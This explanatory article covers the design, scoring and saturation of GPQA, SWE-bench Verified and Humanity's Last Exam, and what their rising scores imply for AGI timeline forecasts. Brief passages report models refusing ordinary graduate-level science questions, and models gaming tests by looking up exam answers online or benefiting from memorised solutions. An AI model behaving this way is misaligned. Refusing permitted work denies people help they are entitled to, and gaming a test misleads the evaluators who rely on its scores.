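# What the saturation of GPQA, SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam shows about AI timelines

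## What the three benchmarks test and what saturation means

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Three come up often in arguments about how fast AI is advancing. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. SWE-bench Verified consists of bug reports and feature requests from real software projects, which a model has to resolve by changing the code. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of questions from specialists in more than a hundred academic subjects. Between 2024 and 2026, frontier models (the most capable at a given time) rose from low scores to near the maximum score on SWE-bench Verified and the hardest part of GPQA, and from single digits to about 60% on HLE.

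Forecasters study that climb for signs that artificial general intelligence (AGI) or transformative AI is approaching. AGI means a system that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many writers use the two terms for the same milestone, and a timeline is a forecast of when it will arrive. A careful timeline is a probability distribution, giving the chance of arrival by each year, because a single date hides how unsure the forecaster is. None of the three benchmarks measures AGI directly. What each can add to a timeline depends on what a model has to do to score well on it, which varies a good deal among the three.

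### GPQA and its Diamond subset

GPQA stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A. David Rein and colleagues introduced the test in November 2023 as a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by domain experts. Other experts then tried to answer each question, as did three skilled people from outside the field who could search the web without restriction. The design relies on comparing these groups, because if specialists get a question right and skilled outsiders with web access get it wrong, the answer probably can't simply be looked up.

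One of the questions appears in Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for an open-source version of the test. It describes two quantum states with lifetimes of a billionth and a hundred-millionth of a second, and the test-taker must pick an energy difference large enough to tell them apart. A short-lived state has an uncertain energy, and the uncertainty is roughly the reduced Planck constant divided by the lifetime, or about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts for the shorter-lived state. Only one of the four options, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger than that. The hard part is knowing which relation applies, since the arithmetic takes only one line.

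The score is the share of questions on which the model picks the right letter, and blind guessing among four options yields about 25%. In *GPQA Diamond*, the evaluation company Vals AI follows the original paper in using two kinds of prompt. One asks the model to reason step by step, and the other also shows it five worked examples first. A short program then searches the reply for the chosen letter, and a right letter earns full credit however the model arrived at it.

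Scores can differ widely even with a procedure this simple. In December 2025 Inspect Evals recorded 65.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while Vals AI lists the same model at 86.6%. This is probably because the model reasoned for less time in the Inspect Evals run. GPT-5.1 is a reasoning model, which means it was trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers, and users can adjust how much it reasons. It finished the Inspect Evals run in about two minutes, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 70 minutes and scored 92.9%.

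Comparisons of models with people on GPQA often mix up human scores from different groups and different sets of questions. For the full set, Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark*, a leaderboard page that summarises the original paper, gives 65% for experts with PhDs in the relevant field, or 74% after discounting mistakes that the experts themselves identified. People from outside the field scored 34%, only nine points better than guessing, although they had more than half an hour and unrestricted web access.

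Most published model scores, however, refer to a subset of 198 questions called Diamond. A question entered Diamond if the expert validators had answered it correctly and at most one of the three non-experts had. This rule makes both groups' scores on Diamond useless as a yardstick. It raises the experts' average by removing questions they got wrong, and it prevents the non-experts' average from exceeding 33%, whatever their ability.

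A fair human score on Diamond has to come from people who played no part in choosing the questions. OpenAI supplied one when it launched o1, the first widely known reasoning model. It recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions and found that o1 beat them (*Learning to reason with LLMs*, 2024). Reports at the time put the experts at 69.7%, and OpenAI's results give o1 77.3% on a single attempt. Inspect Evals credits the 69.7% to the original GPQA paper, and *FrontierScience*, which introduces a later science benchmark, does the same with a rounded 70%. The attribution looks like a mistake, since the original paper's headline figure was 65%, for the full set. In practice, "expert level" on GPQA Diamond usually means about 70%, the score of the experts OpenAI recruited.

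Passing that bar is a narrower achievement than the phrase suggests. o1's scores ranged from 64.7% in chemistry to 92.8% in physics. OpenAI itself cautioned that the result did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD in all respects, only that it was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve. The issue is what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that people take it to measure.

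### SWE-bench Verified

Unlike GPQA's questions, which were written for a test, SWE-bench's tasks come from work programmers had already done on GitHub, a website where software projects keep their code. Users of a project post "issues", which report bugs or ask for features, and programmers answer with "pull requests", which are proposed changes to the code. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the accepted pull requests that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. They then ran those tests before and after each change and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

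For example, one task comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported that a function named `kernS` crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1) because the code tried to read a variable before giving it a value. A programmer repaired the function and, in the same pull request, added a test that calls `kernS` on that expression and checks the result. In the benchmark task, the model receives the code from before the repair and the text of the user's report, and has to find the fault and edit the files. It does not receive the new test or the programmer's repair, which is called the gold patch.

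The grader then runs two groups of tests on the edited code. The fail-to-pass tests, such as the new one for `kernS`, check that the fault is gone. The pass-to-pass tests, which passed both before and after the human repair, check that the model has not broken anything else. The model resolves a task only if every test in both groups passes, and its score is the percentage of tasks it resolves. Because only the tests count, the patch need not resemble the gold patch, be readable or be easy to maintain.

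Much of the difficulty is in finding the code to change. The average project in SWE-bench has 438,000 lines of code in about 3,000 files, and the average gold patch (the reference solution) changes 33 lines in one or two of them. In the first trials, models wrote their patches from files picked out by a keyword search, and the best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. It resolved 4.8% when Jimenez and colleagues gave it exactly the files the gold patch changed, and 5.9% when they also hid most of the code in those files that wasn't near the change.

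Later systems replaced the single keyword search with a scaffold, also called a harness, which is software that gives a model tools, prompts and repeated attempts. A coding scaffold typically lets the model open files, run code, read the error messages and try again. The scaffold can affect the score as much as the model does. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4 resolved from 2.7% to 28.3% of the tasks in an easier 300-task subset of SWE-bench, depending on the scaffold. A SWE-bench score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and a rise over time can come from either.

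OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well models could act on their own, but found that some tasks were close to impossible. One task concerned a setting that the machine-learning library scikit-learn silently ignored. To pass the hidden test, the code had to issue a warning with one exact wording. The task description did not require a warning, and the project's programmers had settled on the wording in a discussion that the model could not see.

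OpenAI worked with Jimenez and colleagues to remove such tasks. It hired 93 Python developers to examine 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the 2,294. Three developers independently rated each task on a scale from 0 to 3, both for how vague the issue was and for how likely the tests were to reject a correct solution. OpenAI discarded a task if any one of them gave it a 2 or 3 on either measure. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in total for these and other faults. From the remaining 540 or so, it assembled the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, including as many of the longer ones as it could and choosing the rest at random. Because one objection was enough to remove a task, the screening probably discarded some sound ones. It also missed some bad ones, as OpenAI later reported in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench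 Verified*.

The screening raised GPT-4o's score with its best scaffold from 16% on the original tasks to 33.2% on the Verified ones. Part of that increase could reflect an easier mix of tasks, since the share that would take a developer more than an hour fell from 22% to 9%. But OpenAI also found that success rates rose among tasks of the same estimated length, as you would expect if impossible tasks had been lowering the scores at every length.

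SWE-bench Verified has no human score comparable to GPQA's, so claims that a model is "superhuman" on it are not based on a measured human result. The developers instead estimated how long each repair would take someone who could work it out. They put 196 tasks at under 15 minutes and only 45 at more than an hour. OpenAI expected that a typical software engineer would not solve every task.

The number of tasks also varies slightly between evaluators. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports *SWE-bench Verified* results on the 484 tasks that run reliably on its own machines. A difference of a point or so between two published scores may therefore come from a slightly different set of tasks.

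### Humanity's Last Exam

By late 2024 models had passed 90% on the older academic tests, and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, joined with the data company Scale AI to build a harder one, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions, with co-authorship and a $500,000 prize pool offered as incentives. The public set has 2,500 questions, of which 41% are mathematics and the rest range from chemistry to classics. One is about how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and another requires translating a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone. About 14% of the questions include an image. Multiple-choice questions with at least five options make up 24% of the set, and the others require a short exact answer, such as a number, which another AI model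 compares with the official one.

HLE is unusual in that several frontier models attempted each question before a contributor could submit it. A question that called for an exact answer went forward only if the models failed to solve it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. In a first round, one to three people with graduate degrees in the relevant field reviewed each question and helped its writer improve it. In a second round, the organisers and expert reviewers approved the best. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, 2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, reports 6,000 candidates at the intermediate stage, which yielded the 2,500 public questions and a private set.

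This procedure made it almost certain that the models of the time would start near zero. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design". They explain that the scores are not exactly zero because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, so it may fail a question during the screening and get it right afterwards. They warn against reading small movements near the bottom as progress. The start of any HLE trend line is also hard to interpret, because the questions were chosen after similar models had failed them. A low score in early 2025 therefore did not show that models knew almost nothing about these subjects.

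HLE also lacks an overall human baseline, and it is hard to see what a useful one would be. Specialists can answer the questions in their own fields, but nobody knows both hummingbird anatomy and category theory at this level, so anyone taking the whole exam would do badly. A high score would show that a model has broader knowledge than any individual, but not how it compares with the relevant specialist on each question.

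The *Nature* article lists models released after HLE in a separate group because their developers had access to the questions. This raises the risk of contamination, which is a model's exposure, in training or during the test, to a benchmark's tasks or solutions. All three benchmarks carry this risk. When OpenAI launched SWE-bench Verified, it noted that models trained on internet text had probably been exposed to its tasks, which are on public GitHub pages. As a precaution, the HLE organisers kept some questions as a private test set. If a model did much better on the public questions than on the private ones, they would have reason to suspect that it had learned those specific questions rather than the subjects.

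### When a benchmark stops ranking models

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and their scores no longer distinguish them. The ceiling is the highest score a model could get by answering correctly, which is below 100% when some questions, answer keys or tests are wrong. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, also requires both conditions. If the leading models merely have similar scores, say around 30%, it calls this stagnation, and a better generation of models may spread the scores out again. The study's definition doesn't refer to human performance. Models outscored OpenAI's experts on GPQA Diamond in September 2024, but the test still separated strong models from weaker ones for a good while afterwards.

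Whether a test can tell two models apart is a statistical matter. Its questions are a sample from all the questions that someone might have written, and with a different sample a model would have scored a little higher or lower. For a score *s*, written as a fraction, on *n* questions, the standard error is approximately

√( *s*(1 − *s*) / *n* )

and 1.96 times this figure gives the usual 95% margin. For a score of 95% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 198), or 1.5 points, so the margin is about 3 points either way. On 500 tasks it is about 2 points. A comparison between two models needs a wider allowance, because both scores carry error. If the models score about the same, the gap has to exceed roughly 1.4 times the single margin.

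| Benchmark | Questions or tasks | Example score | 95% margin | Gap needed between two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 95% | ±3.0 points | 4.3 points (9 questions) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 95% | ±1.9 points | 2.7 points (14 tasks) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 60% | ±1.9 points | 2.7 points (68 questions) |

These margins make it fairly easy for a benchmark to avoid being called saturated. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root when they compute their saturation index, so that large tests do not look precise merely because they are large. On that basis, the margin for GPQA Diamond would be about 11 points.

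Real scores confirm the calculation. On Vals AI's list of September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads GPQA Diamond with 95.45%, and the model in fifth place has 93.94%, a difference of three questions. By the formula above, the leader cannot be distinguished from any of the 23 models below it, down to a score of 90.9%. Because all the models answer the same questions, a question-by-question comparison is more sensitive than the formula, but the top models can differ on very few questions. If the leader missed nine questions and the fifth-placed model missed the same nine and three more, they would differ on only three. When two equally good models differ on three questions, one of them gets all three right one time in four.

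A saturated test also can't measure much further improvement, because models miss so few of its questions. A model that scores 95% on GPQA Diamond has about ten questions left to gain, and fewer if some of those have wrong answer keys. A successor that was slightly better at science would get nearly the same score as one that was vastly better.

By this definition GPQA Diamond is saturated. Vals AI no longer runs it on new models, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls it "clearly saturated" and describes many other reasoning tests in science, mathematics and coding as saturated too. SWE-bench Verified is also saturated. The leading models have similar scores, close to the highest that its remaining flawed tests allow, and OpenAI, which paid for the screening, has stopped using it. HLE is not saturated, judging by the scores found so far. The best models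 score about 60%, which leaves about 1,000 of its 2,500 questions to get right, and with that many questions a three-point lead is enough to distinguish two models. How many of those 1,000 can be answered correctly depends on how many have a wrong official answer.

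## How the scores rose from 2023 to 2026

The best scores on GPQA Diamond rose from a little above guessing to saturation in less than three years. On SWE-bench Verified, they rose from a third of tasks resolved to nearly all of them in less than two. The table lists the best scores on each benchmark. Scores published by a developer or by the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam are dated by the month of publication. Scores from other evaluators and leaderboards are dated by the month the model came out.

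| Benchmark | Date | Model | Score | Scaffold or tools | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Jul 2023 | Claude 2 | 35% | none | Epoch AI |
| | Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 47% | none | Epoch AI |
| | Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54% | none | Epoch AI |
| | Dec 2024 | o1 | 77% | none | Epoch AI |
| | Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | none | Epoch AI |
| | Jul 2025 | Grok 4 | 87% | none | Epoch AI |
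| | Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7% | none | Vals AI |
| | Feb 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.45% | none | Vals AI |
| SWE-bench Verified | Aug 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% | Agentless | OpenAI |
| | Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70.2% | custom scaffold | Anthropic |
| | Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | Anthropic's set-up | Anthropic |
| | Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | Anthropic's set-up | Anthropic |
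| | Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | mini-SWE-agent | Vals AI |
| Humanity's Last Exam | early 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | none | HLE organisers |
| | Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | none | HLE leaderboard |
| | Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 38.3% | none | HLE leaderboard |
| | Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | none | Anthropic |
| | Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 64.7% | web search, code | Anthropic |
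| | Jun 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | none | Anthropic |

The record of GPQA and SWE-bench Verified scores more or less stops in the summer of 2026. Vals AI has archived both benchmarks, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no section on either. Press coverage of the next model in November, such as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, compares it with its rivals on newer tests. HLE scores are still appearing, but the top entry on Scale AI's leaderboard in late 2026 was 54.8%, lower than the scores Anthropic had reported for its own models months earlier.

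### What changed at the steep parts

GPQA scores rose fastest at the end of 2024. In Epoch AI's runs, ordinary chat models had taken a little over a year to improve from 35% to 57%. Then o1 scored 77%. OpenAI had trained it to reason at length through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

The method needs problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code with tests. The model attempts each problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful ones. Attempts in which the model notices a mistake and starts again succeed more often than those in which it commits to its first idea, so the model learns to do this more often. Because nobody has to grade the work by hand, developers can repeat the process on an enormous scale. OpenAI reported at o1's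 launch that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to reason on each question.

Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek give some idea of how much this training raised scores. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base as its chat model DeepSeek-V3, with further training that was mainly reinforcement learning of this kind, and released it less than a month after V3. Epoch AI measured 57% for V3 and 72% for R1.

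Vals AI lists several models both with and without extended reasoning, which allows a similar comparison within single models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 75.3% with it and 67.4% without, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 85.9% and 79.6%, and xAI's Grok 4 Fast scored 85.4% and 62.1%. But extended reasoning can't explain the whole rise, because Opus 4.5 without it still beat o1, which Vals AI puts at 73.2%, and was more than 25 points ahead of GPT-4o. The models must have come to know more science, or learned to reason better in the short explanation that the prompt asks for even without extended reasoning, or probably both.

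On SWE-bench Verified, developers moved from fixed procedures to agents. GPT-4o scored 33.2% with the Agentless scaffold, which had it find the relevant code, write candidate patches and check them, in that fixed order. An agent instead chooses each step based on the result of the last one. To do this, a model must stay focused on the task through dozens of actions, which GPT-4o did badly. Reinforcement learning suits this skill well because a software project's own tests can serve as the reward.

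Scaffold builders at first tried to make up for weak models by adding special tools. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes one popular scaffold, SWE-Agent, that showed the model only 100 lines of a file at a time and checked each edit for errors. Vals AI's current harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line and a description of the task. Claude Opus 5 resolved 97% of the tasks with it, so most of the gain since 2024 must have come from better models.

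Because Vals AI used the same harness for nearly all its runs, its list also shows the rise more clearly than the record scores do. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the spring of 2025, resolved 54.4% of the tasks, GPT-5 resolved 69.0%, and Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 76.4%. Progress then almost stalled, and the best model of February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, reached 78.8%. Over the next five months the top score rose by 18 points, reaching 95.0% with Claude Fable 5 in June and 97.0% with Opus 5 in July.

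Vals AI breaks the scores down by how long the repair would take a person. Opus 5 resolved about 100 more tasks than Opus 4.5, and roughly 57 of them were repairs of 15 minutes to an hour. The success rate rose most on the longest repairs, from 40% to 90% on the 42 tasks rated at one to four hours, and from none to all of the three tasks rated at more than four hours. Better agents would produce this pattern, but so would memorised solutions, because they help most where a model used to fail. It isn't possible to tell the two explanations apart from the scores alone.

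HLE scores have risen more steadily, with no single jump like o1's, because o1 was among the first models tested on it, scoring 8.0%. The University of Sydney (2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the leaderboard in January 2026 with 38.3%, followed by GPT-5 with 25.3%. On 1 May, Scale AI listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first, with 46.4%.

Calibration on HLE improved along with accuracy. Models must state their confidence in each answer, and Scale AI uses this to compute a calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. At launch, the errors were above 80 points and accuracies were below 10%, meaning that models were nearly certain of their answers even though almost all of them were wrong. In late 2026, the leading model had an error of 39 points and the runner-up had an error of 20.

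### Scaffolds, settings and missing tasks

Some of the differences in the table come from how the tests were run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70.2% with a custom scaffold and 62.3% without one. Brand and Denain, who report both figures, found larger effects for other models. GPT-4o scored 23% with SWE-Agent and 33.2% with Agentless. A later version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless. In Epoch AI's runs, some models often failed to call the tools correctly, so they failed the task whether or not they could have found the bug. Some scaffolds also generate several solutions and submit the one that looks best, which costs more than most users would pay.

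Vals AI found that two models scored lower in their developers' own coding products than with the bare harness. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from 88.6% to 85.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 dropped from 82.6% to 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex. The likely reason is that the models did less work on each task in these products. GPT-5.5 took about seven minutes and cost $1.36 on an average task with the bare harness, compared with under two minutes and $0.65 in Codex. The difference for Opus 4.8 was similar.

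The effort setting alone can change a model's score. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two-thirds*, Opus 4.5 matched the best SWE-bench Verified score of its cheaper predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at medium effort and beat it by 4.3 points at high effort. A chart that plots one point per model shows only one of these two valid results.

Scores can also rise because an evaluator changes its procedure. On 12 February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, its test environments and its limits on how much text a model may process per task. When it ran the key models again, their scores improved significantly. Epoch AI's default graph now leaves out the older results. A chart that joined the two series would show a jump in early 2026 caused by the new procedure, not by better models.

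By comparison, the number of tasks hardly matters. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, mostly to avoid tasks that would not run on their machines. Epoch AI found that its own 16 omissions would change GPT-5 Mini's score only from 59.9% to 59.8%. The model's access to information during the test matters more. Epoch AI cuts off the network and deletes the later history of each project, because the model might find the human-written fix in either.

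### The several versions of an HLE score

Tools raised Claude Mythos Preview's HLE score by 7.9 points and Claude Mythos 5's by 5.5, from 59.0% to 64.5%. To limit how much web search could help, the organisers looked in April 2025 for questions that models of the time could answer with search but not without it, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. The search tools of 2026 are much better, and code execution helps with calculations that a model might otherwise get wrong. Anthropic now lists HLE under "agentic search" in its system cards, which fairly describes what the version with tools tests.

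Web search also gives models a new way to cheat, since people discuss HLE questions online. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, it blocked known sources of these discussions, had another model read the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if Mythos Preview had found it on a page about the exam.

Tools explain only part of the gaps between published HLE scores, however. Scale AI scored Claude Opus 4.7 at 36.2%, whereas the aggregator AI Stats lists Anthropic's own figure with tools as 54.7%. For GPT-5.4 Pro, the corresponding figures are 44.3% and 58.7%. If tools add five to eight points, as they did for the Mythos models, much of each gap must come from something else, possibly reasoning effort or the choice of judge. Scale AI uses OpenAI's o3-mini to judge the answers, while Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6, but Scale AI expects the choice of judge to make only small differences.

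Some HLE scores leave out the 14% of questions that include an image. Scale AI kept a separate text-only table for models that cannot read images. o3-mini scored 13.4% on that table, which is not comparable with o1's 8.0% on the full set. A September 2026 score of 61.4% also covers only the text questions. On the whole exam, the same model could score from 53%, if it got every image question wrong, to 67%, if it got them all right. The organisers have also released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions on which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.2%. Because HLE-Diamond is a different test, that score does not continue the HLE trend.

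Safety filters also complicate recent scores. Claude Fable 5 declines some questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and Anthropic offers a fallback that passes them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models independently, used the fallback when it scored Fable 5 at 53% on HLE. The education company DeepLearning.AI reports in *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* that Vals AI's GPQA Diamond score for Fable 5 falls from 93.18% with the fallback to 55.56% when refusals count as failures. Opus 4.8 therefore correctly answered more than a third of the GPQA Diamond questions.

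### Developers' scores against independent ones

Developers run many of the tests themselves and have a motive to publish flattering scores. Epoch AI checked the published GPQA Diamond scores of one leading model from each of eight developers against scores from its own tests.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
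| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Epoch AI compared its own score for each of eight models with the score the developer had published. (Mistral had published no score, so Epoch AI used a third party's score that Mistral endorsed.) It divided each difference by the standard error of its own score, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Epoch AI concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare.

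The check could not have caught a small exaggeration. Standard errors were two to three points, so a published score had to differ from Epoch AI's by about four to six points to count as significant. That threshold was more lenient than necessary, because both sides used the same questions and much of the error presumably reflects which questions happen to be on the test. Six of the eight published scores are higher than Epoch AI's, by amounts that would hardly alter the curve. The average difference is 0.7 points, so inflated reporting could explain very little of the climb from 35% to 95%.

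The same may not hold for SWE-bench Verified, where the developer also picks the scaffold. ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* reports November 2025 launch scores of 80.9% for Opus 4.5 and 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, a lead of almost five points. On Vals AI's common harness, both models score 76.4%.

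## The view that saturation shows broad and fast progress towards AGI

Some forecasters take this climb as a sign that AGI is only a few years away. An early example is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the first essay of his series *Situational Awareness*, he called it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, depicts AI surpassing the best humans at every cognitive task around 2027. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives no date for AI that can develop its own successor, but warns that it could arrive before most institutions are ready.

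Proponents of this view argue that experts wrote tests they expected to last, and that the same general-purpose models reached high scores on nearly all of them, often within a year or two. They add that claims that models could not do some kind of task kept turning out to be wrong. Programming is one of the abilities that improved most, and AI companies build AI by programming, so on this view progress in programming should speed up progress in other abilities.

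### The level reached and the speed of progress

Someone who makes this case may rely on the level that models have reached or on how fast they got there, and different evidence counts against each. Kokotajlo relied on both when he began work on the AI 2027 scenario in 2024, as Lifland recalls in the podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026). Kokotajlo thought the level was already high, with models very good at most things except long-horizon agency, which means making steady progress on a task with many steps, noticing mistakes and changing approach when stuck. He also thought progress was fast enough that every benchmark would saturate by the end of 2027 if its trend continued.

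The claim about the level fails if high scores overstate what models can do, or if more than one big thing is missing. The claim about speed is less sensitive to inflated scores. If familiar questions add five points to every model's score, scores still rise just as steeply. Only inflation that grew over time would exaggerate the rise. But Kokotajlo's observation covered only the benchmarks that existed in 2024. People mostly build benchmarks for tasks that a program can score, so those benchmarks are probably a poor sample of everything AGI would have to do.

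Aschenbrenner relies almost entirely on speed. In a footnote, he predicts that models will saturate every existing benchmark but says this is "not saying much", because it mostly reflects how hard it is to write a difficult enough test. His forecast starts from the growth of inputs to the models. He estimates that training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow about threefold a year, for a combined tenfold increase. He adds further gains from "unhobbling", meaning tools, scaffolds and training that let a model use abilities it already has. He uses the benchmarks as evidence that larger inputs have reliably produced better models. The forecast would fail if inputs kept growing but models stopped improving, and he thought a shortage of training text might cause this.

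Because a saturated benchmark can't measure further progress, both Anthropic and *AI 2027* turned to the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Anthropic puts it at about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Anthropic acknowledges that such curves may turn out to be S-curves, but says it has not yet seen one level off.

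The earliest dates need more than a steady trend. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, gave a probability of 40% to 45% to a pattern in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, their central estimate, then all the later ones together, however many there are, bring the total to only

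4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

and the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years. The reasoning is that a model able to finish a month-long project already has most of the skills for a two-month one. Lifland now gives about 90% to some form of acceleration, but he told AXRP that this belief is not very sensitive to past data. The recorded climb therefore lends little support to the part of the forecast that brings AGI closest.

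### Hard tests and general models

Aschenbrenner's best example of a test that seemed out of reach is MATH, a set of high-school mathematics competition problems. In 2021 the best models solved about 5% of them. The paper that introduced MATH expressed doubt that larger models alone would improve the score much, and one researcher told its creators that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond models' abilities. A year later the best models solved 50%, and by 2024 they solved more than 90%.

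He named GPQA as one of the hardest remaining tests and expected models to beat it within "the next generation or two". About three months later, o1 outscored OpenAI's experts on it. He had also guessed at the method, suggesting that a little reinforcement learning might teach models to catch their own errors and search for other solutions. This was a real success for the people who trusted the trend, because he made the forecast before the result was known.

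But the inference from "experts find this hard" to "models are nearly experts" assumes that what is hard for people is also hard for models. Skilled outsiders fail GPQA questions largely because they lack years of study in the field, while a model has been trained on much of the scientific literature. The inference would be doubtful if models did worse on questions that people find easy. SWE-bench Verified also fits the inference poorly, because nobody designed its tasks to be out of reach and many are quick fixes. It supports the argument in a different way, because its tasks came from real software projects.

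Epoch AI has collected scores on several other tests, which can be used to check both difficulty and breadth. The table shows results for four OpenAI models over one year, with the higher score given where there were two runs.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o (Aug 2024) | o1 (Dec 2024) | o3 (Apr 2025) | GPT-5 (Aug 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 49% | 77% | 82% | 85% |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 23% | 62% | 80% | not listed |
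| SimpleBench (common sense) | 18% | 40% | 53% | 57% |
| VPCT (physical scenes in pictures) | 40%* | 37% | 52% | 66% |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 0% | 9% | 10% | 25% |

*A version of GPT-4o from November 2024.

The breadth of the progress is impressive because these models improved at science, programming and mathematics together, whereas a chess program improves only at chess. But two results in the table fit less well with broad progress. GPT-5 scored 28 points lower on SimpleBench, whose problems people find easy, than on GPQA Diamond. And when o1 gained 28 points on GPQA Diamond, its score on the physical scenes did not improve, although o3 and GPT-5 later did better.

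The argument works only if most of the gains come from a shared improvement in ability. A company could produce a similar table by training one model on many kinds of test-like problems, with each kind raising the scores in only one row. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to look at tasks that nobody trained for, where a shared improvement should still raise the scores.

### Short-lived tests and failed predictions

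Even carefully made tests have not lasted long. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, said on the institute's podcast that GPQA was a success because it took about two years to saturate. CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, lasted a shorter time. Anthropic reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the test 15 months later.

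Tom Adamczewski meant MirrorCode, a software benchmark he developed for Epoch AI and METR, to be very hard, but models saturated many of the early tasks while he was still working on it. In each task, a model has to rewrite an existing program from its documentation, without access to the source code. The model can run the original program to see what it does. The hardest task that models could definitely do was to rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines that converts formatted text into web pages. Adamczewski guessed that this would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI.

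How long a test lasts depends on its design as well as on the models. MirrorCode specifies exactly what the program has to do and lets the model compare its work with the original any number of times, and models trained by reinforcement learning do best with that kind of feedback. If tests with vaguer goals lasted much longer, the quick saturation of the others would reflect the type of task more than progress towards AGI. Burnham doesn't think unsolved tasks are running out. Anyone who spends half a day failing to get a model to do a useful job has a starting point for a new benchmark.

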